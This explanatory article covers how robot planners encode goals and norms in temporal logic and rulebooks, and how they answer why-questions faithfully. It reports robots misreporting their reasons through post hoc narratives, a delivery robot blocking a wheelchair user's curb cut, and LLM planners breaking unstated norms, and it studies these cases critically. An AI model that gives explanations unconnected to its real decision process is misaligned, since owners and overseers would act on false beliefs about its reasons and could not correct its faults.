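# How robots can explain their actions by the goals and norms their planners weighed

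## What is someone asking for when they ask a robot why it acted?

Explainable robotics studies how robots can give people reasons for what they do. It lies between automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions, and research on human-robot interaction. It also borrows from the philosophy of action, in which philosophers have long asked what makes something *the* reason for an act. Much work on explainable AI concerns classification, such as why a network gave an image a certain label. Robots raise a further problem because they usually carry out tasks in rooms and streets they share with people, where people expect one another to respect property, keep out of the way and avoid doing harm.

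A robot asked "why did you do that?" can report the goals and rules that determined its choice, or it can compose a sentence that sounds like a reason. Both answers may use exactly the same words, so a listener can't tell from the words alone which kind of answer the robot gave.

### What a planner does

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a household robot that is asked for a cold carbonated drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Suppose this robot has a *planner*, the part of a robot that chooses actions by comparing their predicted results against its objectives. The planner works with a simplified description of the house. A *state* is the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the planner can represent. For example, the robot is in the kitchen with an empty gripper, and there are warm cans in the pantry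 and ice in the freezer. An *action* is something the robot can do to change the state, such as driving to the pantry or grasping a can. The robot's *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from request to delivery.

Actions sometimes fail, so the planner needs to allow for chance. The usual tool is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which models a decision problem as states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, write theirs as ⟨S, A, T, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and s₀ is the starting state. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that doing action a in state s leads to state s′. If grasping a can works nineteen times in twenty, T is 0.95 for the state with the can in the gripper and 0.05 for the state with the gripper still empty. "Markov" means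 that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

Those four items don't determine which trajectories are better than others. Many MDPs include a numerical reward to do that, but Arnold and colleagues leave it out because their robot follows only separately stated objectives. An *objective* is anything the planner is meant to achieve or avoid, whether a task goal (deliver a cold drink), a cost (time, battery charge) or a norm. A *norm* is a rule about what is required, forbidden or allowed while the robot pursues its goals, such as "Do not take what belongs to the lodger." Engineers can write norms in formal languages that a planner evaluates directly.

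If the robot can meet all its objectives at once, it only has to find a trajectory that does so. But if the only cold can in the house belongs to the lodger, the planner needs a *preference ordering*, its ranking of outcomes when its objectives cannot all be met. A robot that ranks the property norm above speed will pour a warm can over ice and arrive a few minutes late. One with the opposite ranking will hand over the lodger's can. Both robots have the same goal, the same norm and the same information about the house, so an explanation that mentioned only those things could not account for the difference between them.

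### Causes, purposes and norms

According to Arnold and colleagues, a robot that works among people should be able to explain how it came to act as it did, what the action was for, and which norms it took into account.

A *causal explanation*, which meets the first demand, is an account of what in the robot and its surroundings brought the action about. It has to cover both the robot's internal processes and the picture of the world those processes used. The need for one is clearest when something goes wrong. A robot that drops a cup may have a weak gripper, or it may have misheard an instruction and let go on purpose. These faults need different repairs, but the broken cup looks the same either way. Arnold and colleagues also insist that a regularity is not yet a cause, using an example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from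 the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. Similarly, an observer might learn to predict a robot very well from its past behavior without knowing what produces that behavior.

A *purposive explanation*, which philosophers also call teleological, is a forward-looking account of what an action was for. Someone who hears that the robot has gone to fetch a drink will expect it to come back with one, and will also expect that it would have gone to the cellar if the drinks had been there. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the purpose in the explanation must correspond to a plan or goal inside the robot, or these expectations will eventually fail. They grant that in some joint tasks people need only predict what the robot will do, but in their view this makes explanation less important in those tasks rather than making prediction a kind of explanation.

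An imagined case illustrates the normative demand. A robot that is low on power finds a child standing in front of its charging station, so it stays where it is. Without mentioning a norm, we could say only that the robot failed to recharge. To explain why it stayed, we also need to mention the rule against risking a collision with a child and say that this rule outranked the goal of recharging.

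In everyday English, "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Sakai and Nagai take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They give the drink-fetching robot an answer to each. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" explains how come the robot is not going to the refrigerator. "So that you can have a cold carbonated drink when heading out later on" explains what the trip is for. Sakai and Nagai consider the second kind of answer particularly important. That seems right for a user who doubts whether the robot has understood the request, but a user writing a shopping list will find the first more useful.

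English has no such phrase for asking about norms. People tend to ask about them by naming something the robot did not do, as in "Why didn't you just take the cold one?" The alternative in a "why this and not that?" question is called its *foil*. Arnold and colleagues cite a review of social-science research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found that why-questions imply a contrast, which the speaker usually leaves unsaid. "Why did you go to the pantry?" may mean *instead of the refrigerator*, in which case the answer is that the refrigerator holds no drink the robot may take. It may also mean *instead of finishing the floor*, in which case the answer is that the request for a drink ranked higher. Both answers are true, but neither helps a person who meant the other question. Miller's review also found that people want a selection of causes rather than the complete list, and which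 causes the robot should select depends largely on the foil.

### Why citing a norm does not yet justify the act

Arnold and colleagues argue that an explanation that refers to norms must still describe accurately why the action occurred. Its purpose is not to clear the robot of blame or assign responsibility, though a robot that names a norm can sound as if it were defending itself. They worry that the language of justification makes it easy to offer excuses, since a designer can attach it to any behavior, including behavior that no norm guided. If nothing in the robot represents helping, they argue, then "I'm just trying to help" becomes "crass and manipulative".

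The robot that ranked speed above property can fully explain its action by saying, "I took the lodger's can because fast delivery ranks above the rule about other people's things." That does not justify the action, because the ranking itself is wrong, and the complaint should go to whoever set it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reasons. Normative reasons count in favor of an act, motivating reasons are those in light of which someone acts, and explanatory reasons account for the act whether or not they favor it. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the fact he took as his reason does not exist, but his belief still explains what he did. Similarly, a robot might drive to the pantry because its memory wrongly lists the refrigerator as empty. Its accurate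 answer is "my records showed no drink in the refrigerator". Saying "there was no drink in the refrigerator" would be false and would hide the error that its owner needs to correct.

Arnold and colleagues are not always consistent on this point. Their opening summary asks for explanations along "justificatory lines", and they later write that a robot can in part justify its behavior by showing that no alternative would have met its objectives better. The passages are compatible if the justification is conditional, so that the comparison justifies the act only to someone who already accepts the robot's objectives and their ranking. Anyone else can use the comparison to identify which objectives or rankings they object to.

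Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, uses "justified" in a further sense when he defines three abilities. A system has *explainable agency* if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has *normative agency* if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has *justified agency* if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. His example is a driver who rushes a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital, speeding, running red lights and briefly driving on the sidewalk, while taking care not to hit anyone. The driver later explains that saving a life had priority over traffic law and politeness. This explanation consists almost entirely of norms, including the ones the driver broke, and depends on how the driver ranked them. Justified agency is therefore close to what Arnold and colleagues call normative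 explanation, and neither amounts to showing that the act was right.

Langley also hypothesized that any system with the first two abilities will have the third without additional mechanisms, because a planner can treat norms as another kind of goal. He presented this as an empirical claim that could be false, and proposed testing it by giving one agent the two abilities separately, combining them, and checking whether the agent produced acceptable normative explanations. He allowed that norms might differ from ordinary goals in ways that require their own mechanisms.

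### Having a reason and acting because of it

A robot can give a false explanation even if it mentions only goals and norms it really holds, because it may not have acted on the ones it mentions. The American philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction for human action in a 1963 paper, whose argument Speaks (2004) lays out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A reason for an act consists of a favorable attitude towards acts of some kind (wanting, valuing, thinking it a duty) and a belief that this act is of that kind. But a person can have both, and perform the act, without having done it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbor. She recognizes both as reasons to vacuum then, but may act on only one of them.

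Davidson held that the reason for which someone acted is the one that caused her to act. His main argument, on Speaks's reading, was that nobody had a better account of the word "because". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of philosophers now share his view that reasons are mental states. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, reports that most philosophers have sided with Davidson on causation, but holds that several opponents have met his challenge without appeal to causes, and so offers a different argument for the causal view. These disputes matter little for robots, because a robot's goal is an item in a program, and whether that item entered into a particular computation is an engineering question. The distinction between having a reason and acting because of it applies to robots whichever theory of human reasons is correct.

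*Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness, is the match between an explanation and the process that produced the action. Suppose the drink-fetching robot also has a norm against disturbing a sleeping baby, and it takes a longer route through the hall instead of crossing the nursery. Asked why, it says it did not want to wake the baby. The route complies with the norm, but the robot's map showed the nursery door as locked, so the planner never considered crossing the nursery, and the robot would have gone through the hall even without the norm. The reply names a reason that the robot had but did not act on. Its owner now believes that the norm kept the robot out of the nursery, and may leave the door open tomorrow because of that belief.

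Citing a real cause of an action is also not quite enough to make an explanation faithful. Speaks repeats Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go. Similarly, a robot's gripper could open because planning how to set down a cup overloaded its processor. For a planner, then, "I did it for this objective" should mean that the objective affected the action through the comparison of outcomes, not by accident.

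A *post hoc narrative* is an account of an action composed afterward without access to what decided it. The person or program composing it works from the visible behavior and general knowledge of what robots are for, so it may be correct, but only by luck. Langley's agents would also answer after the event, but from a record. While planning and acting, they would store the alternatives they considered and the reasons for preferring one, and later retrieve whatever bears on the question. Langley held that plausible stories composed without such a record should not count as explanations, even when the decision procedure is too opaque to report. He concluded that opaque policies learned from large training sets do not qualify for explainable agency.

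### The patrol robot and the delivery robot

Arnold and colleagues discuss two incidents from 2019 in which people badly needed an answer from a robot. News reports from the time confirm the core of both stories but differ on some important details.

The first concerns a patrol robot near Los Angeles. Arnold and colleagues place it on a boardwalk; NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) places it in Salt Lake Park, in the city of Huntington Park. When a fight broke out in the parking lot, a bystander named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and repeatedly pushed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way. Her companion called 911 while the robot continued on its pre-programmed route, pausing occasionally to ask visitors to keep the park clean. One woman left in an ambulance with a bleeding head. The police chief told NBC News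 that the button was not yet connected to his department. Its calls went to Knightscope, which builds and leases the robots.

Arnold and colleagues imagine a bystander asking the robot, "Why won't you call the police?", a question that states its foil, calling the police. They suggest that the robot could have described its general role, cited the rules it operates under, or said that only an authorized city official could redirect it. Given what NBC News found, none of these answers would have helped Guebara much. She needed to know where the button's signal went, which is a causal fact about the installation, not about goals or norms. The robot also may not have weighed any goals, since it was following a fixed route. If it had said that litter took priority over fights, that would have been a post hoc narrative.

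Knightscope also had a reason not to explain fully what its robots can do, since an executive confirmed to NBC News that public uncertainty about their abilities helps them deter crime. The park had no sign describing the robot's functions, but the police chief said this was because he did not want to advertise features that were not yet working.

The second incident took place in Pittsburgh on October 21, 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship delivery robot standing in the curb cut, the lowered section of curb that makes a level passage between street and sidewalk. By her account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, the robot did not move even as the walk signal was ending. She got out of the street by climbing the curb beside the cut, a move that she says, as quoted in Girma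 (2020), causes "a painful jolt" and could have left her stuck halfway up.

Accounts agree that the robot was waiting to cross the road but differ on how it came to wait in that spot. Arnold and colleagues write that it was designed to wait there until the light changed. In The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), Starship spokesman Henry Harris-Burland said that the robots are meant to wait behind the curb ramp and blamed a mapping error at this intersection. If the robot was following its design, the waiting rule is bad and needs changing everywhere, whereas a mapping error would only require correcting a map. Harris-Burland also said that Starship was updating and reviewing all its other intersections, so the company's response does not quite settle which explanation is right. Ackerman doubted that any waiting place would be free of the problem.

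The normative question has a clearer answer if Arnold and colleagues are right about the software. They describe a robot with no concept of blocking someone's way or of a request to move, so it could not truthfully have said that it had weighed Ackerman's need for the ramp against its own errand. The university paused its tests less than two hours after she described the incident on Twitter, and Starship's spokesman gave the company's explanation the next day.

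## How are goals and norms written so that the planner decides by them?

The limit that Arnold and colleagues describe in the Starship robot applies to every planner. An objective can affect a choice only if the planner can evaluate it, and a faithful explanation can cite only what affected the choice. So when engineers write a robot's *specifications* (its objectives and norms in a formal language), they determine much of what it will be able to explain.

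### Goals and norms in temporal logic

Whether an act breaks a norm often depends on what came before it. Carrying a watch out of a shop is fine after paying and theft otherwise. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for conditions of this kind. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot has left the store", and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It then adds four operators for time:

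- Gφ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- Fφ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- Xφ, "next": φ is true at the next step.
- φ₁Uφ₂, "until": φ₁ stays true until φ₂ becomes true, which it eventually does.

A standing prohibition has the form G¬φ, and a duty that applies only in circumstances C has the form G(C → φ). Arnold and colleagues prefer such formulas to numerical rewards partly because their operators are close to English words. People can read and correct the formulas, and a program can turn them back into sentences when the robot has to explain its actions.

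Exceptions need more care to write. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. But if the user is highly distressed, it should open them even if the user is undressed. Earlier formalizations treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which the paper says leads to logical inconsistencies. Engineers can avoid "unless" by stating when the duty applies: G((asked ∧ (¬undressed ∨ distressed)) → X open). A robot with this formula can cite the user's distress as its reason for opening the curtains on someone undressed. Without the second exception, it could not act on that reason or report it.

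Arnold and colleagues illustrate their own method with a shopping robot, which also appears in Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot has enough money for either but not both. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy it, or leave the store. Its owner wants it to leave with everything, and it must not leave with anything it hasn't paid for. For the watch, the goal and the norm are:

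F(leftStore ∧ holding(watch))

G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(watch) ∧ ¬bought(watch))

If the goal of bringing home everything is written as a single statement about all the items, it is false when any item is missing, so a robot that brings home only the glasses fails as completely as one that brings home nothing. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore extend LTL to a *violation enumeration language* (VEL), in which formulas can refer to objects and the planner can count the objects for which a formula fails. In effect, VEL makes a separate copy of the specification for each object, so each missing item and each theft counts as a separate violation. The shopping robot's two specifications become four formulas, a goal and a norm for each of the two items.

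### From formulas to a plan

An LTL formula describes a whole trajectory, possibly an endless one, but a robot has to choose its actions partway through. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore accept only specifications that are safe or co-safe. A specification is *safe* if every trajectory that violates it can be shown to do so after finitely many steps. The norm against theft is safe because once the robot is outside with an unpaid watch, nothing it does later changes the violation. A specification is *co-safe* if every trajectory that satisfies it can be shown to do so after finitely many steps. The goal of leaving with the watch is co-safe. These definitions come from Arnold and colleagues; the 2020 paper swaps them by mistake, although it labels its examples correctly. A demand that the robot hold some item infinitely often is neither safe nor co-safe, since no finite trajectory could confirm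 or refute it.

A program then converts each formula into a *finite state machine*, which reads the trajectory one step at a time and stores only the information relevant to that formula. The machine for stealing the watch has two states, "not stolen" and "stolen". It switches to "stolen" if the robot leaves the store holding a watch it has not bought, and never switches back. The machine for the watch goal similarly switches from "not achieved" to "achieved".

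These machines need little memory because the description of the shop already records purchases. But a norm such as "once you have put an item back, don't pick it up again" needs a machine that records that the item was put back. An ordinary reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state and action, so to express this norm as a reward, engineers would have to add that memory to the state by hand.

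Next, the planner combines the shop with the machines in a *product MDP*. A state of the product has the form (s, q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄), where s is the state of the shop and each q is the state of one machine. The actions and their probabilities stay the same, and the machines update as the robot moves. Each product state thus contains everything about the past that the specifications depend on. But each additional two-state machine can double the number of product states. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms take time exponential in the number of specifications and would scale poorly to large problems.

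The planner scores each product state with a *satisfaction vector*, which has one entry per formula: 1 for an achieved goal, −1 for a broken norm and 0 otherwise. If the entries are, in order, the glasses goal, the watch goal, theft of the glasses and theft of the watch, a robot that buys the glasses and leaves ends with (1, 0, 0, 0). A robot that buys only the watch but leaves with both items ends with (1, 1, −1, 0). The reward for each step is the change in the vector during that step, so the rewards along a trajectory add up to the final vector.

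Finally, the planner uses *value iteration* to find the best action in every product state. It starts every state at a value of zero. For each action, it then adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, averaging if several states could follow. The best result becomes the state's new value, and the planner repeats the process until the values stop changing. Suppose the robot is holding both items and has bought only the watch. If it leaves now, it will end with (1, 1, −1, 0), and if it first puts the glasses down, it will end with (0, 1, 0, 0). Neither vector is better in every entry, so the planner needs a preference ordering to choose between them.

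### What is a theft worth?

Every specification has a *priority* and a *weight*. The weight determines how much a violation counts relative to violations of other specifications with the same priority. To compare two trajectories, the planner adds up the weighted violations at each priority level and compares the totals, starting with the highest level. It considers a lower level only if the levels above it are tied, so no number of lower-priority specifications can outweigh a higher-priority one.

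The table gives the robot's four main options. Its last two columns show the total cost when thefts and missing items have equal priority and a missing item has weight 1.

| What the robot does | Thefts | Missing items | Cost if theft has weight 1 | Cost if theft has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buys one item, leaves the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buys one item, steals the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
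| Steals both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Arnold and colleagues give the norm against theft the higher priority. The planner therefore rejects both options that involve theft and compares missing items only between the two honest options, so the robot buys one item. In their example, it buys the glasses. If the owner asks why it didn't choose the watch, the only faithful answer is that the choice was arbitrary, because the robot's objectives favored neither item.

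With equal priorities and equal weights, buying one item ties with buying one and stealing the other. If theft has half the weight of a missing item, the robot steals one item but still buys the other, because stealing both would bring the total weight of its violations to 1 instead of 0.5.

The tie shows that an observer may be unable to infer a robot's priorities from its behavior alone. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that engineers can add a lowest-priority objective that penalizes every action, so that the robot takes the shortest of equally good trajectories. Buying one item takes three actions (pick up, buy, leave), and taking the second item along requires a fourth. The tie-breaker would therefore make the robot buy one item and leave the other, as it does when the norm against theft has higher priority. But here the norm only cancels out the benefit of the second item, and the robot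 leaves it to save an action. The explanation "I left the watch because stealing is never worth it" would be true only of the robot that gives the norm higher priority.

Kasenberg and colleagues agree that engineers could in principle replace priorities by giving theft a very large weight, provided it exceeds the sum of all the lesser ones. To choose that weight, however, the engineers need to know how many lesser violations are possible, and a robot may not know in advance how many objects it will find. Arnold and colleagues illustrate priorities with the example that nobody would kill a party guest to avoid forgetting names, no matter how many names. If killing had a weight of 1,000 and forgetting a name a weight of 1, the robot would kill to avoid forgetting 1,001 names. Even if it reported these weights accurately, it could not truthfully say that it would never kill for that reason.

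When outcomes are uncertain, strict priority lets even a tiny risk of breaking a higher-priority norm outweigh any lower-priority goal. Suppose one payment in a million fails without the robot noticing. Any purchase then carries a small expected number of thefts, while leaving with nothing carries none. Because avoiding theft has priority, the planner will always send the robot home empty-handed. "I did not want to risk stealing" would be a faithful explanation, and the owner could see from it that the specification needs changing.

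### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Priorities and weights rank every pair of outcomes, even if nobody has thought about how some of them compare. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, introduced an ordering that deliberately leaves some pairs unranked, and used it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives an outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The rule against harming people, for instance, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies rather than just count violations, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake. A rulebook doesn't rule out any outcome, because a car must do something even when every option is terrible.

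The designer may rank one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues apply this definition to a car with an obstacle ahead. The car can drive up to the obstacle and get stuck, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane line to leave more room. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, so both ways past the obstacle are better than stopping behind it. Squeezing past violates the clearance rule, and crossing the line violates the lane-keeping rule. If the designer leaves these two rules unranked, the two maneuvers are unranked too.

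The nuTonomy planner needed a complete order, so the developers added priorities until it had one. Ranking lane keeping above clearance made the car squeeze past, and the reverse ranking made it cross the line. Slutsky, quoted in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, suggests that the law could fix some base priorities and let manufacturers add others consistent with them. A car's explanation could then distinguish the priorities the law required from those the company chose, as long as the engineers recorded who set each one, since the ranking alone would not show this.

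Two rules of equal rank in a rulebook have no exchange rate that the planner could report until the designer merges them into a weighted sum. For example, if theft and missing items were ranked equally, buying one item and stealing the other would be incomparable with buying just one, whereas VEL with equal weights makes them tie.

In one of the 2019 experiments, the researchers gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, even though it would hit the vehicle there, which was driving against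 the traffic, at a higher speed. A faithful explanation of that second choice could be uncomfortable because it would have to mention avoiding blame.

Rulebooks originally compared only outcomes that were already known. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning by giving every rule a measure of risk and a threshold below which the risk counts as zero. A suitable threshold would solve the shopping robot's problem with failed payments, since a one-in-a-million chance of theft would no longer rule out every purchase. Wongpiromsarn also proves that any alternative that is better than the chosen trajectory on one rule must be worse on another rule that does not rank lower, so the planner can answer any proposed improvement by naming that other rule.

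The wording of the individual rules matters as much as their order. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, formalized 19 driving objectives and found that their ordering agreed well with human judgments about which trajectories were better. Keeping a distance from other vehicles can be scored in their work by the worst single violation along the trajectory or by the sum of all violations. A car that comes very close to another vehicle once may score worse on the first measure, but better on the second, than a car that stays slightly too close throughout. The explanation "I chose this path because it kept a better distance" is therefore incomplete unless the listener knows which measure the planner used.

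Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would require about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". A product MDP with a separate machine for each of 200 rules would be far too large to search exhaustively.

### When everything becomes one number

Many planners combine all their objectives into a single reward or cost. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that this makes it hard to see why a robot chose what it did or whether its priorities were right. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), which is about ships that must follow collision rules, raises the same concern. In the shop example with equal weights, a total cost of 1 could mean one missing item or one theft, and a robot that stored only the total could not say which.

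A planner loses the record of which specifications a trajectory violated when it adds the violations together and discards the parts. Using weights doesn't by itself cause this loss, since a VEL planner with weights still stores the satisfaction vector and can look up the violated specifications. Some planners therefore keep the parts of their reward separate so that they can explain their choices.

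Some total scores do show which rules were violated. Chang and colleagues use a score in which each violated rule adds 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With four strictly ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each total corresponds to exactly one set of violations. But in their example, neither of the bottom two rules outranks the other, so the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A score of 9 then means that the car violated the top rule and one of the bottom two, but it doesn't show which one. The score also doesn't reflect how badly the car violated each rule.

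### Norms that nobody wrote down

All these methods assume that someone has written the norms. But a household robot will also encounter norms that its owner never thought to mention, such as washing a dish after using it. Robots that plan with large language models might have learned such norms from training data, and *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they act on them. It used 550 simulated scenes in which a planner could achieve an ordinary goal with or without violating a norm. The planner saw the scene and received the goal, but its instructions did not mention the norm.

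Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%, so the robot failed at its task in some of the compliant trials. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the instructions named a broad category such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the specific rule. The planners never washed the dishes they had used unless the instructions stated that rule, and then they did so in only 42.7% of trials.

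A further comparison suggests that the models broke norms mostly because they did not detect that a norm was relevant. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the important objects in the scene, without mentioning any norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. These were short tasks in synthetic scenes, so the percentages may not apply to real homes.

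The reason for a violation matters if someone later asks the robot about it. If the robot says "I left the dish because finishing your errand was more important," it implies that its planner weighed the dish against the errand. Zhao and colleagues attributed failures to not inferring the norm in 47.3% of the trials without guidance, and to a tradeoff between goal and norm in only 6.8%. A classifier assigned these labels, so they are not a record of how the models decided. If the labels are roughly right, the robot would usually have to say that it had not considered the dish.

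Engineers can also try to extract unwritten norms from recordings of acceptable behavior and turn them into specifications. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) do this with *signal temporal logic*, a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities such as speed and distance. Their recordings contained only good behavior, so they made bad examples by altering them, for instance so that a vehicle sped or tailgated. A language model then proposed formulas, and an evolutionary search kept those that best separated the original recordings from the altered ones.

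The method produced a formula from logs of people steering robots along sidewalks. The formula has 17 clauses, all of which must always hold. One requires at least 0.48 meters of clearance. Another requires 0.6 meters unless at least three people are nearby, which makes sense as a norm, since people accept less space in a crowd. The method also recovered rules from driving logs, such as stopping at red lights. The researchers used these rules to veto a language-model driver's actions in simulation and replace them with safer ones. Collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3.

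A robot that changes course because of such a veto can truthfully cite the clause that its original action would have violated. But it can't justify the 0.48 meters beyond saying that this figure fits how people drove the robots in the logs. The formula doesn't rank its clauses, so the robot could not say that one norm had outranked another. The method also finds only norms that its measurements and altered recordings can represent. The altered recordings about crowd density improved the formula's ability to detect violations of that kind, but only 4% of that improvement remained when the researchers withheld all of them. The method could not find a norm about ownership unless someone added a signal for who owns what.

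A robot that has a mined formula may still act for another reason. Nukapotula and colleagues also ran their system on a real wheeled robot in an office, where a separate distance monitor with a 1-meter limit triggered the changes of plan. A faithful explanation of why that robot replanned would cite this limit rather than the norms from the sidewalk logs.

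## How does such a planner work out the answer to a why-question?

The shopping robot's planner can rank any two trajectories by the goals and norms they violate. Kasenberg and colleagues' algorithm uses this ability again when someone asks the robot why it acted as it did. It turns the question into a formula, has the planner look for the best trajectory that fits the foil, and compares that trajectory with what the robot did.

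A why-question assumes something about the robot's behavior. For example, "Why didn't you buy everything?" assumes that the robot never bought at least one item. Kasenberg and colleagues write this premise as a formula ψ, so the foil is ¬ψ, in which the robot buys every item. Any safe or co-safe formula can serve as ψ, so people can ask about a single action, the order of several actions or the whole trip.

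The program that translates English into formulas has to get small words right. In the 2020 paper's table of examples, the premise given for the question of why the robot didn't leave with everything is that it left with nothing, which is false if the robot bought the glasses. Arnold and colleagues give the correct premise, that the robot left without at least one item.

### Three steps

Once it has the formula, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

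1. It checks whether ψ is true of the trajectory the robot actually followed. If ψ is false, the robot corrects the questioner.
2. It sets aside all the robot's objectives and plans with ¬ψ as the only one. If even this plan does not achieve ¬ψ, then nothing the robot could have done would have achieved it, and the robot says so.
3. It restores the objectives, adds ¬ψ with a priority above all of them, and plans again. It then compares the new trajectory with the real one by the robot's original objectives.

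Because step 3 gives the foil top priority, the planner accepts any violation, including theft, to satisfy it. But among the trajectories that satisfy the foil, the planner still picks the one that ranks highest by the robot's own ordering. If the real trajectory is at least as good as that one, it is at least as good as every other trajectory that satisfies the foil, so only one comparison is needed.

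Suppose again that the robot has money for only one item, ranks the norm against theft above the goal of bringing things home, and has bought the glasses. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) show how it answers four questions. The first, "Why didn't you buy anything?", has a false premise, so the robot replies, "I bought the glasses." The premise of "Why didn't you buy everything?" is true, but step 2 finds no trajectory in which the robot buys both items, so it replies that buying everything was impossible.

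Next, someone asks why the robot did not *leave the store* with everything. This was possible, because the robot could have stolen something, so the algorithm reaches step 3. The robot replies that it could have done so, "but that would have broken more important rules". Asked how it would have left with everything, the robot says it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left. This would have broken the rule against leaving with things it had not bought, in this case the glasses. Asked how that would have been worse, the robot says leaving with unbought glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

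In this alternative, the robot steals the glasses it actually bought and buys the watch instead. A listener might expect a smaller change, in which the robot buys the glasses as before and steals the watch. Both versions involve one theft and no missing items, so the planner could return either. The algorithm looks for the best alternative, which may not be the one most like what happened. Belle (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, looks for a sequence of actions that changes the outcome while staying close to the original plan. If the shopping robot's planner chose the closest of several equally good alternatives, its answers would be easier to follow and the result of the comparison would not change.

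### What the robot keeps in memory

The algorithm returns an *explanation structure*, which stays in memory until the next why-question so that the robot can answer the follow-up questions without planning again. The structure records the type of answer, the alternative trajectory, and the formulas that the real and alternative trajectories each violate. The type determines which sentence template the robot uses for its first reply, and the other parts supply the details.

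Each violated formula comes with *minimal evidence*, the smallest set of facts about the trajectory that proves the violation. Each fact pairs a time step with a statement that is true or false at that step. The 2020 paper has an example with a single item that the robot cannot afford. The robot leaves at once, so its trajectory has only step 0, in the store, and step 1, outside. Two facts prove that it failed to bring the item home: it was not holding the item at step 0 or at step 1. In the alternative, the robot picks up the item and walks out. Three facts about step 2 prove the theft: the robot has left the store, is holding the item, and has not bought it.

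One moment is enough to prove a theft, but proof that the robot never achieved a goal must include a fact from every step, so it grows with the length of the trip. There can also be several smallest sets of facts that prove this. For example, a robot that picks up an item, buys it and leaves is never outside while the item is on the shelf. At each of the two middle steps, the robot is still inside and the item is off the shelf. Either fact is enough for that step, so there are four equally small sets.

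Kasenberg and colleagues designed this evidence for a listener who understands the rule perfectly but did not see what happened. Someone who watched the robot but doesn't know its rules would need the rules explained instead. The robot's spoken replies don't yet include the evidence, but it is available if a user wants proof.

### When the alternative would have been just as good

The fourth question is "Why did you buy the glasses?" The robot could have avoided buying them, so the planner looks for the best trajectory without that purchase and finds one in which the robot buys the watch. Both trajectories leave one item behind and involve no theft. The robot replies that it could have avoided this purchase, "and that would not have broken more important rules". When the questioner asks for details, it says that it would have bought the watch and left, but failed to bring home the glasses.

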